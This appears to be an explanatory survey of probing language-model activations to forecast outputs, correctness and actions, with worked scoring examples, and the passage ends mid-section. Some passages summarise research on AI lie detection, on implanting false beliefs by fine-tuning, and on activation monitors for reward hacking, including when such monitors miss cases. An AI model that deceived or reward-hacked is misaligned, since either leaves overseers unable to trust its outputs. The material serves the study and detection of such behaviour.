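# Predicting a language model's behaviour and errors from its internal activations in high-stakes use

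## Background: activations, probes and how their predictions are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. Before and while it writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that never appear in its output. Activations carry information about what the model will write and, to some degree, about whether its answer will be right. Researchers extract this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. The technique matters most in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where a wrong answer can do serious harm and it is expensive to have experts check for errors.

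When a hospital pharmacist asks a model whether two drugs are safe together, the reply will be fluent whether or not it is right. Someone with a pharmacist's training has to look up the answer to check it, and if they do this for every reply, the model saves no time. A bank that uses a model to pull figures out of annual reports has the same problem, as does a court office that uses one to sort case files. They need some sign, besides the answer itself, of which answers are likely to be wrong, so that experts can focus on checking those.

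In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) had nine clinicians rate a model's answers to 140 medical questions, with one clinician rating each answer. The clinicians judged 29.7% of the answers potentially harmful. The study also tested whether agreement between repeated answers could warn of errors without a clinician's review. The model, Google's Flan-PaLM, answered each of a set of US medical licensing questions 41 times, and the researchers counted how many of its answers agreed. Its accuracy was 67.6% on the full set and 82.5% after they withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement. Answering some questions and withholding or referring the rest is called selective prediction, and the share answered, here 55%, is called coverage. However, 41 runs take far more computation than one, and agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model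 makes every time.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every token a starting list of numbers that combines what the token is with where it stands in the text. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block does further computation on the result. Neither block replaces the list. Each one computes a change and adds it on, as the update equations in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) make plain:

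x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Here x_l is the token's list as it enters layer l, x_mid is the list halfway through the layer, and x_(l+1) is what the next layer receives. This running sum, which each layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Later papers usually credit this description to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, the model converts the final list into one score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The token probability is the probability the model gives in this way to a possible next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

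An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer, and researchers usually copy it from the residual stream. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. In models of this size, one token produces 131,072 numbers across all layers, and a 500-token question produces more than 65 million. A probe normally uses a tiny part of these, often just the activation for one token at one layer.

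### The probe

No person can tell anything from 4,096 raw numbers. Given enough labelled examples, though, it is easy to fit a classifier to them. The standard choice is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The activation h is a list of numbers, and the weights w are another list, with one weight for each number in h. The term w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. Adding the bias b, a single number, gives a total z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z to a value between 0 and 1, so that a total of zero becomes 0.5 and large positive totals come close to 1. This value, p, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong (or right, if the researcher reversed the labels).

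For an activation of only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and bias b = −0.4, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, so p is about 0.60.

To find w and b, a researcher has the model answer many questions with known answers, saves an activation for each, and gives each answer a correctness label, right or wrong. A fitting routine then looks for the weights and bias that make those labels most probable. This doesn't change the model. Running the model takes nearly all the computing time. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used about 160 hours on graphics processors, mostly to collect activations from six models. Training one of their probes, a close relative of logistic regression, on 10,000 saved activations took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

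Keeping the probe this simple makes its success easier to interpret. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. If that measurement separates right answers from wrong ones, the information must already have been fairly explicit in the activation. A large classifier could succeed by doing some of the computation itself. Even a simple probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it writes the answer, though that may not matter much to an auditor who just wants a warning.

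### How AUROC scores a predictor

A risk score is useful if wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model answers seven questions and gets three wrong. A probe scores the wrong answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the right answers 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing every wrong answer with every right one makes twelve pairs.

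| Wrong answer's score | Right answers with a lower score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 |

Ten of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, so a predictor that gives every answer the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

To turn a ranking into decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which an answer goes to a reviewer. AUROC can't be used to choose it because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5, the reviewer in this example sees three answers and catches two of the three errors. At 0.35, the reviewer sees four answers and catches all three errors. At 0.8, the reviewer sees only one answer, and two errors are missed. The AUROC is 0.83 in all three cases. The best threshold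 depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a missed error does.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. If each of the four right answers were replaced by a hundred with the same score, there would be 3 wrong answers and 400 right ones, and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But at the threshold of 0.35, the reviewer would have to read 103 answers to find the three errors, instead of 4. A predictor with a high AUROC can therefore produce mostly false alarms if the model is usually right, as a model that a hospital is willing to deploy presumably is.

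AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dividing all seven scores by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but a predictor that put the worst answer's risk at 90% now puts it at 9%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case. A predictor trained on trivia questions ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was a poor 0.194. (Zero is perfect, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25.) Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC only a little, to 0.987, but reduced the Brier score to 0.042.

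### Three levels of access

A predictor's inputs depend on how much access its user has to the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) arrange access in levels, each of which includes the levels below it. At the lowest level, the user sees only the text of the reply, but can still ask the model how confident it is, or repeat the question and measure output consistency, as Singhal and colleagues did.

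Token probabilities distinguish a YES that the model gave a probability of 0.99 from one it gave 0.51. The two replies look the same on the screen, but the second deserves more suspicion. For questions with two possible answers, such as YES and NO, the margin is a useful summary. It is the difference between the model's output scores for the two answers. Longer answers are harder to summarise because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length and on how frequent its words are. A true sentence full of rare names can therefore be less probable than a short false one.

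The highest level of access includes the activations. To get them, a user has to either run the model on machines they control, which in practice requires published weights, or make an arrangement with the developer. Developers are reluctant to give this access, and Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and privacy among the reasons.

They also measured how much each level of access helps with one task, telling lies from honest replies in four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes were small neural networks. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer after that added 0.01 or less. More data did not fully make up for missing activations. The average AUROC was 0.92 with 100 example replies and one layer of activations, but 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no activations. These results are a good reason to ask for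 at least one layer, but they have two limits. First, the probes reached 0.99 on the type of lie in their training data but averaged 0.67 on other types. Second, a lie in that training data meant a wrong reply from a model under instructions to deceive, about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. An honest mistake may not leave the same trace, because the model may have computed nothing that marks the answer as false. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, dispute how much of the information that probes find is missing from the output scores.

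### Early history

Probing predates the current kind of language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it through studies from 2015 onwards that tested whether a network's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) called their linear classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers that take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, a probe after the first block misclassified 94% of test images and one after the last block misclassified 31%, with almost unbroken improvement in between. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic later sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a language model with 52 billion parameters, then trained the model to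 predict, from the question alone, the probability that its answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the missing last word of a passage. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model, so this was not a probe in Alain and Bengio's sense.

The other early line of work concerned whether statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used the logistic formula above without labels. They completed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and looked for weights that made the two versions' probabilities of being true add up to one without both being 0.5. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this gave 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% from the models' own output probabilities and 83.7% from logistic regression with labels.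 Four months later, Azaria and Mitchell fitted a small neural network to activations from 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, always testing it on a topic left out of training. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that this classifier, which had been trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues found that the label-free method could detect some prominent feature other than knowledge. Similar problems persist with newer models. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many of the eight published probes they tested failed on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. In *Did you lie?*,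 Cooney (2026) found that detectors based on activations or token probabilities did better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lie, but did much worse on 13 models trained to contradict their own verified beliefs.

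## Predicting what a model will do and predicting whether it will be right

Researchers commonly train probes to predict five things, and a probe that predicts one of them well may be useless for another. The pharmacist's question about whether two drugs are safe together can illustrate all five.

| Target | What the probe estimates | Where the training labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Output or action | Will the reply be YES? | The reply |
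| Correctness | Will the reply be right? | The reply, checked against a reference |
| Truth of a statement | Is "these drugs are safe together", which the model has just read, true? | The reference alone |
| Output consistency | Would the model give the same reply again? | Repeated runs |
| Property of the input | Does the question mention a blood thinner? | The question |

There are published examples of each. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes a probe that predicts an action, namely whether a model will call an external tool, such as a search engine, or answer directly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted correctness from the question alone. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier judged the truth of statements that the model merely read. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*,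 predicted how often a model would repeat its answer. For input properties, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, recovered the digits of two numbers they had asked a model to add, with 88% to 100% accuracy.

Some targets are also harder to label than others. A program can usually label actions, output consistency and input properties. Labels for correctness and truth need a reference answer, which in medicine or law an expert often has to provide.

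### The argument from activations to actions and correctness

There is a general reason to expect actions to be easier to predict than correctness. It runs as follows:

1. The model's weights and its activations for the prompt fix the output scores for the next token.
2. The sampling rule, which is the procedure for picking a token, turns these scores into probabilities. Repeating the two steps fixes the probability of every possible reply.
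3. Anything that an observer can read off the reply, such as a YES or a call to a tool, therefore has a fixed probability too. In principle, someone with the weights, the activations and the sampling rule could calculate it.
4. Whether the reply is right also depends on the world, which is not part of the model.
5. A probe can therefore predict correctness only through something in the model that tends to go with being right.

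The sampling rule limits how well anyone can predict a single reply. Suppose the output scores for YES and NO are 2 and 1, and no other token is likely. Ordinary sampling picks YES with probability 0.73. Halving the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, raises this to 0.88, and always taking the highest-scoring token makes YES certain. Under ordinary sampling, even the best possible predictor would get about 27% of replies wrong, because a random draw decides each one.

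Predicting a model's behaviour from its activations is also harder in practice than in principle. The activation at the last token of the prompt only partly shapes a long reply, because the model also uses its activations for all the earlier tokens. The model may also have a lot of computation left to do, which a small probe can't reproduce. Prediction is harder still for agents, which are models that take actions through tools. When a tool returns a search result or a bank balance, the model receives new information, so its activations from before the call could not have determined what it does next.

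An example illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose a model tells a pharmacist on Monday that two drugs are safe together, and on Tuesday researchers discover a dangerous interaction. The pharmacist could ask the same question again and get the same reply from the same weights and activations. The correct label for that reply would now be "wrong", but no probe on the activations could detect the change, because its input would be the same.

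Correctness probes can still work, because some properties of a model's computation tend to accompany right answers. The subject may be familiar from the training data, the question may be easy, or one candidate answer may dominate with no close competitor. Each of these can also be true when the answer is wrong. For example, a model can be familiar with a subject and still have learned something false about it.

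### A model taught a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, in effect tested this argument by changing the model rather than the facts. In one case they generated articles, textbook passages and other documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They repeated this for other false claims, ranging from plausible news events to an inverse cube law of gravity.

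Next they fitted logistic regression probes to activations from layer 35 of the altered model, using general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They applied the probes to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted claim and the other the real fact. For most kinds of claim, the probes usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. Fine-tuning cannot change which statements are true, so the probes must have been measuring something about how the model represented the statements. For ordinary general knowledge, that property happens to correlate with truth.

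The exception was egregious falsehoods, such as the gravity law. These contradict much of what the model has learned, and that conflict may leave a trace that a probe can detect. Telling the model in its prompt that the false claim was true also reversed many of the probe's verdicts, even though models that had only been prompted often gave up the claim when challenged. This is a concern when a model works from documents, because an error in one might shift a truth probe in the same way.

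Slocum and colleagues got a more hopeful result from a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible claims. The probes had also been trained on other implanted falsehoods with correct labels, which an auditor would not normally have. An outdated dosing rule that a model picked up from its training data would presumably be hard to detect too, since it is plausible and was once correct.

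### Behaviour that probes can predict before the first word

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested a wide range of targets with much the same method. In their main experiments, they took the activation for the last token of the prompt from layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, before the model had written anything, and trained linear probes on it to predict what the model would do. The probes gave a prediction only when their confidence passed a threshold. They set the threshold on separate examples so that about 90% of the confident predictions would be right.

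The first use was to save computation. The model classified texts, for example by topic or sentiment, or answered multiple-choice questions, and it wrote out its reasoning before each answer. If the probe confidently predicted the final answer, the system returned that prediction and skipped the reasoning. Across 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average. The smallest saving was 4.7%, and the largest loss of accuracy was 1.34 percentage points. In a separate test on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets that the probes had not trained on, the average saving was 81% and the average loss of accuracy was 2.3 points.

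Average accuracy on the 27 datasets rose by 0.46 points. Ashok and May found that the model was more likely to be wrong when its answer differed from the one the probe had predicted, so replacing its answer with the probe's sometimes helped. This disagreement can only be seen after the model has answered, so it can't be used to forecast errors. But it does suggest that questions on which the probe mispredicts the model's answer are often hard for the model too.

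They also predicted several other behaviours:

| Behaviour | Share of test cases with a confident prediction | Agreement with what the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer an unanswerable question | Over 15% on one dataset, 44% on another | Over 90% |
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% | Over 90% |
| Failing to produce a specified data format (JSON) | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | At least 84% |
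| Giving a low-confidence answer | Typically about 4% | High |

Longer replies were harder to predict, which fits the argument above, since the model does more of its computation after the probe reads its activations. Larger models were easier to predict.

Ashok and May's probes failed on one target: predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Accuracy was poor throughout and close to random. They explained that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, nothing in its activations indicates that its answer is wrong.

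Later work, including that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, does report success, but differences in design make it hard to say why. A model can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and no activation can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. But luck alone would not reduce a good probe's performance to chance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, getting 10 of those right. A probe that perfectly recognised guessing would still have an AUROC of 0.93.

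The choice of activation and label may matter more. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes choosing the best of several token positions and layers for each probe, then testing that choice once. Some of these probes predict whether one answer is right, and others predict the model's success rate on a question, which averages out some of the luck. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) also uses an expected rate of correctness, on mathematics problems. Its probes had Brier scores from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. These are better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, but that is a weak baseline. If a model is right 90% of the time, always predicting 90% scores 0.09.

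### Familiarity, difficulty and conflict

If correctness probes work indirectly, they should fail on errors that lack the usual warning signs. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found this pattern in errors that come from familiar associations. They gave two models 12,293 factual sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that has often seen Obama's name next to Chicago may wrongly answer "Chicago". The same strong association would have produced a correct answer to a question about where he worked.

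To find errors of this kind, they blocked the model's attention from the person or thing the sentence was about and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as driven by an association when the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 of these errors and 7,381 others, which had little connection to the subject. They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers.

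| Predictor, on Llama 3 8B | AUROC, errors from strong associations | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The method in the last row needs no access to the model. Counting how often people look up the subject on Wikipedia did nearly as well as a probe on the easily detected errors, which suggests that much of what the probe detected there was how familiar the subject was. The activations added something on the harder errors, but 0.69 is a weak result. Some of the gap between the two columns arises because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how strongly the answer depended on the subject, but the low figure in the left column is still a problem for an auditor.

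Errors from associations also make up a larger share of errors on popular subjects, where a model looks most reliable. They were about 1% of all errors for the least popular subjects and 29% for the most popular. A pharmacist mostly asks about widely used drugs, so a test on obscure facts could make a probe look better than it would be at the pharmacy.

Difficulty can mislead in a similar way. A probe may score well across many questions just by detecting the hard ones, and difficulty is a property of the input. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, therefore also compares different answers to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little to a simple measure of difficulty in comparisons across questions, but they could still help distinguish two answers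 to the same question, where difficulty is the same. Villuri and colleagues likewise found that, on new data, four simple measures of difficulty, including prompt length, outperformed every probe that used activations from before the model's answer.

Arithmetic is the clearest case of conflict between candidate answers, because researchers can look for the right and wrong answers separately. Sun and colleagues gave the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 327+471. They took activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer, and concentrated on the hundreds digit, where it made most of its errors. They balanced their 800 sums so that the model got half of them right.

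One set of probes predicted the digit the model was about to write, with about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. Another set predicted the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. The model was wrong half the time, so the second set could not have done this by copying the model's answer. The activations evidently contained information about both digits. This allowed a very simple error detector, which predicted both digits and raised a warning when they differed. Most of the detectors that Sun and colleagues tried, including some trained directly on correctness, were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict.

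The probes may have been doing the addition themselves. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 and found that the digits of both input numbers were already easy to recover there, but the correct sum was not. If the probes could add, they should have been able to compute the sum from those digits. This is good evidence that the probes were not adding, but it is not conclusive, because later layers might arrange the inputs in a form that makes the sum easier for a small probe to compute. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes clean up partial, noisy information about the result, and do not claim that the model stores a finished correct answer.

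The detectors also worked on simple word problems, where the model wrote each calculation step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums classified these steps as right or wrong with about 85% accuracy. In a further test on 685 steps, the best detector flagged 178 steps that were wrong and 22 that were right. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the errors.

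Addition is a favourable case for this method because the model can compute the correct answer from the question alone. Similarly, a model that has been given an annual report can find a revenue figure in it. But a question about whether two drugs interact doesn't supply the information needed to answer it. If the model never learned the correct answer, its activations may not contain one for a probe to find alongside the answer the model gives.

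### Forecasting an action and detecting one under way

When predicting a model's actions, timing matters as much as accuracy. A forecast made before the model acts leaves time to stop it, which is essential if the action is making a payment or deleting a file. Detection during or just after the action can use more information.

*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) compares the two directly. Its forecasting method uses the prompt's activations to predict the average activation of the coming answer, then applies a probe trained on real answers to that prediction. This beat a probe applied directly to the prompt's activations in all four groups of behaviours tested, although some gains were small. A third probe, which had access to the finished answer, served as the comparison for detection.

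Studies of tool use show that a model's choice of action can be detected early. The probes in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* predicted whether a model would call a tool. Their predictions reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) across many layers and token positions in nearly every model. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, linear probes could detect the decision to use a tool before it appeared in the visible reasoning.

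The details of a tool call usually become fixed later than the choice of tool. In an experiment without a probe, *SPORK* (2026) made the model Qwen3-32B begin a tool call immediately after its first token, and compared this call with the one the model made when free to reason first. The name of the tool matched in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but the exact arguments (the details passed to the tool) matched in only 7.6% to 83.9%. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the share of calls with matching arguments rose from 7.6% at the start to 61.0% after four-fifths of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. A monitor with the same limits might predict that an agent will transfer money long before it could predict the amount or the recipient.

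*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a similar gain for activations. A small neural network predicted an agent's next action with 41.5% accuracy from activations before the agent reasoned and 66.5% from activations afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For predicting longer sequences of actions, though, the activations from before the reasoning were more useful.

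### Forecasting a model's future runs

Levy and colleagues read one complete run of a reasoning model, including its answer, and forecast what would happen in other runs. One target was output consistency, the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. They ran the model ten times on each question, so if seven runs answered A and three answered B, each A run was labelled 6/9, or 0.67, and each B run 2/9, or 0.22. The other target was how much the answer would change if they removed a given part of the prompt, which is useful to an auditor who wants to know which facts a decision depended on.

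Their forecaster is much larger than a probe. It is a full copy of the model with a small prediction network attached, and training adjusts all of it. They measured its accuracy with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. On Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.740 for output consistency, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the text of the same runs, scored 0.224 and 0.267. For the effect of removing parts of the prompt, the forecaster scored 0.653, compared with 0.417 for GPT-5.4 and 0.522 for Claude Opus 4.6. It used less than one ten-thousandth of the computation estimated for those two models, although someone must first do the repeated runs that supply its labels.

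To see how much the original activations contributed, Levy and colleagues froze the main model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and trained only the attached network. This version is the closest to a probe.

| Version, on OLMo-3-7B-Think | Output consistency | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole copy trained | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Whole copy trained, starting from random weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
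| Model frozen, only the attached network trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

In the middle row, a network that started with random weights, and so had no prior knowledge of language, did as well as the frozen model on one target and much better on the other. A good part of the forecast must therefore come from patterns in the text of the runs rather than from the model's own activations.

The forecaster also did poorly on new material without further training. When Levy and colleagues held out one of their three datasets, the forecaster's correlations for output consistency on that dataset were 0.242, 0.005 and 0.118. Training it for up to about 600 more steps on the new dataset raised them to 0.539, 0.438 and 0.193. Predicting how consistent a model's outputs will be is different from predicting whether they will be correct.

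### Detecting reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it scores highly on whatever measures its performance without doing what its developers wanted. For example, it might fill an answer with phrases that raise its score. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that checks for signs of reward hacking while a model writes.

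They fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, training one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. The monitor takes activations from several layers at every token and passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a small number of active features, and then through logistic regression. It averages the resulting probabilities over tokens and layers, and classifies the response as reward hacking if the average is at least 0.5. Although the monitor produces an estimate at each token, it classifies the response only after averaging over the whole answer or the whole stretch of reasoning, so it detects reward hacking rather than forecasting it.

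Wilhelm and colleagues also tested the monitor on versions of the models trained on data with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. They treated GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the truth and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases caught. F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.946 on these mixed versions. On the versions trained entirely on reward hacking, it was 0.961 for Llama, 0.903 for Falcon and 0.784 for Qwen.

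The training labels are a weakness because they recorded which version of the model an activation came from, not whether that response was reward hacking. The monitor may therefore have learned partly to recognise the effects of the fine-tuning. Its agreement with GPT-4o's judgements is evidence against this, but does not rule it out.

In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that stopped a response based on its first few dozen tokens could therefore do well on Llama but miss most cases on Qwen.

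Monitors with the same F1 score can have very different rates of false alarms. A monitor that scores 0.76 could catch every case but be wrong in 39% of its alarms, or it could raise no false alarms but miss 39% of cases. The difference would matter even more for agents, which Wilhelm and colleagues did not test, because an agent can produce hundreds of responses in one task. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, and these mistakes were independent, a harmless task with 100 responses would set off at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

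## How a correctness predictor is built, and when it reads the model

A correctness probe is simple to build, but its results can be misleading if the model's answers are graded carelessly or if the probe is chosen using the same questions that later test it. The researcher also has to decide when the probe should read the model's activations. As with predicting actions, reading earlier leaves more opportunity to intervene but provides less information.

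### The training procedure

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether a probe could predict from the prompt alone whether a model's program would work. The procedure is small enough to follow from start to finish:

1. Collect questions with known answers. These were 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, each with tests that a correct program must pass.
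2. Let the model answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters, wrote one program for each task.
3. Grade the answers. 178 programs passed their tests and got the label "right", and the other 266 got the label "wrong".
4. Store activations. Here they came from the last token of the prompt, at each of the last eight of the model's 36 layers. Each activation was a list of 2,560 numbers.
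5. Set aside a random fifth of the questions, here 89 tasks, for the final test.
6. Fit probes on the remaining questions and choose the best. There were 40 candidates, one for each combination of eight layers and five strengths of penalty on large weights. Di Cicco fitted each candidate on four-fifths of the remaining tasks, scored it on the other fifth, and rotated the fifths.
7. Test the chosen probe once, on the questions from step 5.

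Over 50 random divisions of the tasks, the average AUROC was 0.881. The separate test matters because the best of 40 candidates leads partly by luck, and using the test questions to choose it would inflate the reported score. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the best probe for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 0.891 on the questions used to select it and 0.846 on new ones. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) chose their best layer without a separate set of questions, which they list as a limitation.

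Even with careful selection, the probe's score of 0.881 could partly reflect length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, though the probe still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco subtracted from the activations whatever a linear fit on prompt length could explain. Each program also had to fit within 1,024 tokens, so some of the failures may be programs that were cut off at the limit, and a probe could score well partly by predicting how long the program would be.

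Programs are easy to grade with tests, but other answers need a judge, who can make mistakes. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini grade solutions to mathematics problems, then paid master's students to grade 1,000 test solutions from each of three datasets. The students agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91% to 95% of them. Grading errors at that rate can hide a difference of a few points between two probes. They would presumably be more common in medicine or law, where a right answer is harder to recognise.

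### Difference of means and logistic regression

The simplest probe needs no fitting routine. Miglani and colleagues average the activations that go with right answers, average those that go with wrong answers, and subtract:

v = mean(h | right) − mean(h | wrong)

The score of a new answer is v·h, and a high score means the answer is probably right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the same kind of probe.

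Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and a model gave three right and three wrong answers. The average activation is (6, 3) for the right answers and (4, 2) for the wrong ones, so the difference is v = (2, 1). Each score is twice the first number plus the second.

| Answer | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (2, 3) | 7 |
| Right | (6, 3) | 15 |
| Right | (10, 3) | 23 |
| Wrong | (0, 2) | 2 |
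| Wrong | (4, 2) | 10 |
| Wrong | (8, 2) | 18 |

Six of the nine pairs are in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.67. The second number separates the groups perfectly, since it is 3 for every right answer and 2 for every wrong one. The difference of means depends mostly on the first number, because the groups' averages are further apart on it, and does not account for how much that number varies within each group. Logistic regression with only a light penalty on large weights depends almost entirely on the second number and puts all nine pairs in the right order.

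Dividing each number by its spread first would also fix the difference of means in this example, but that doesn't work in general because the numbers in real activations vary together. The difference of means is still useful when there are thousands of numbers and only a few hundred answers. Logistic regression can then find weights that fit the training answers by chance, and the difference of means is less prone to this because it has nothing to tune.

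### What counts as success when answers vary

A model that samples its tokens can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. In ten runs, for example, it might give the right answer four times and two different wrong answers three times each. Whoever builds a correctness predictor therefore has to decide what counts as getting the question right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses four definitions.

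| Definition | What it measures | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success rate | The probability that one run is right | About 0.4 |
| Greedy answer | Whether the model is right when it always takes the highest-scoring token | Needs a separate run |
| Majority vote | Whether the most common answer is right | Right |
| Pass@K | Whether at least one of K answers is right | Right, with K = 10 |

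A pharmacist who sees a single sampled reply needs the expected success rate. A majority vote would count this question as a success even though most of the replies are wrong. Pass@K is even more lenient, because a model that is right on 30% of runs has an 83% chance of giving at least one right answer in five.

The expected success rate also takes the most compute to measure. The estimate is the number of right answers divided by the number of runs, K. If the true rate is 0.6, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.22 with five runs and 0.07 with 50. Labels this noisy can make a probe look worse than it is.

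### When the probe can read

| Reading point | Computation already spent | What a warning can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of the prompt | One pass over the prompt | Writing an answer at all |
| First token of the answer | One more token | Most of the writing |
| Points along the reasoning | The reasoning so far | The rest of the reasoning |
| Token that carries the answer, such as YES | All the reasoning before it | Showing the answer or acting on it |
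| End of the finished answer | The whole answer | Using the answer without a review |

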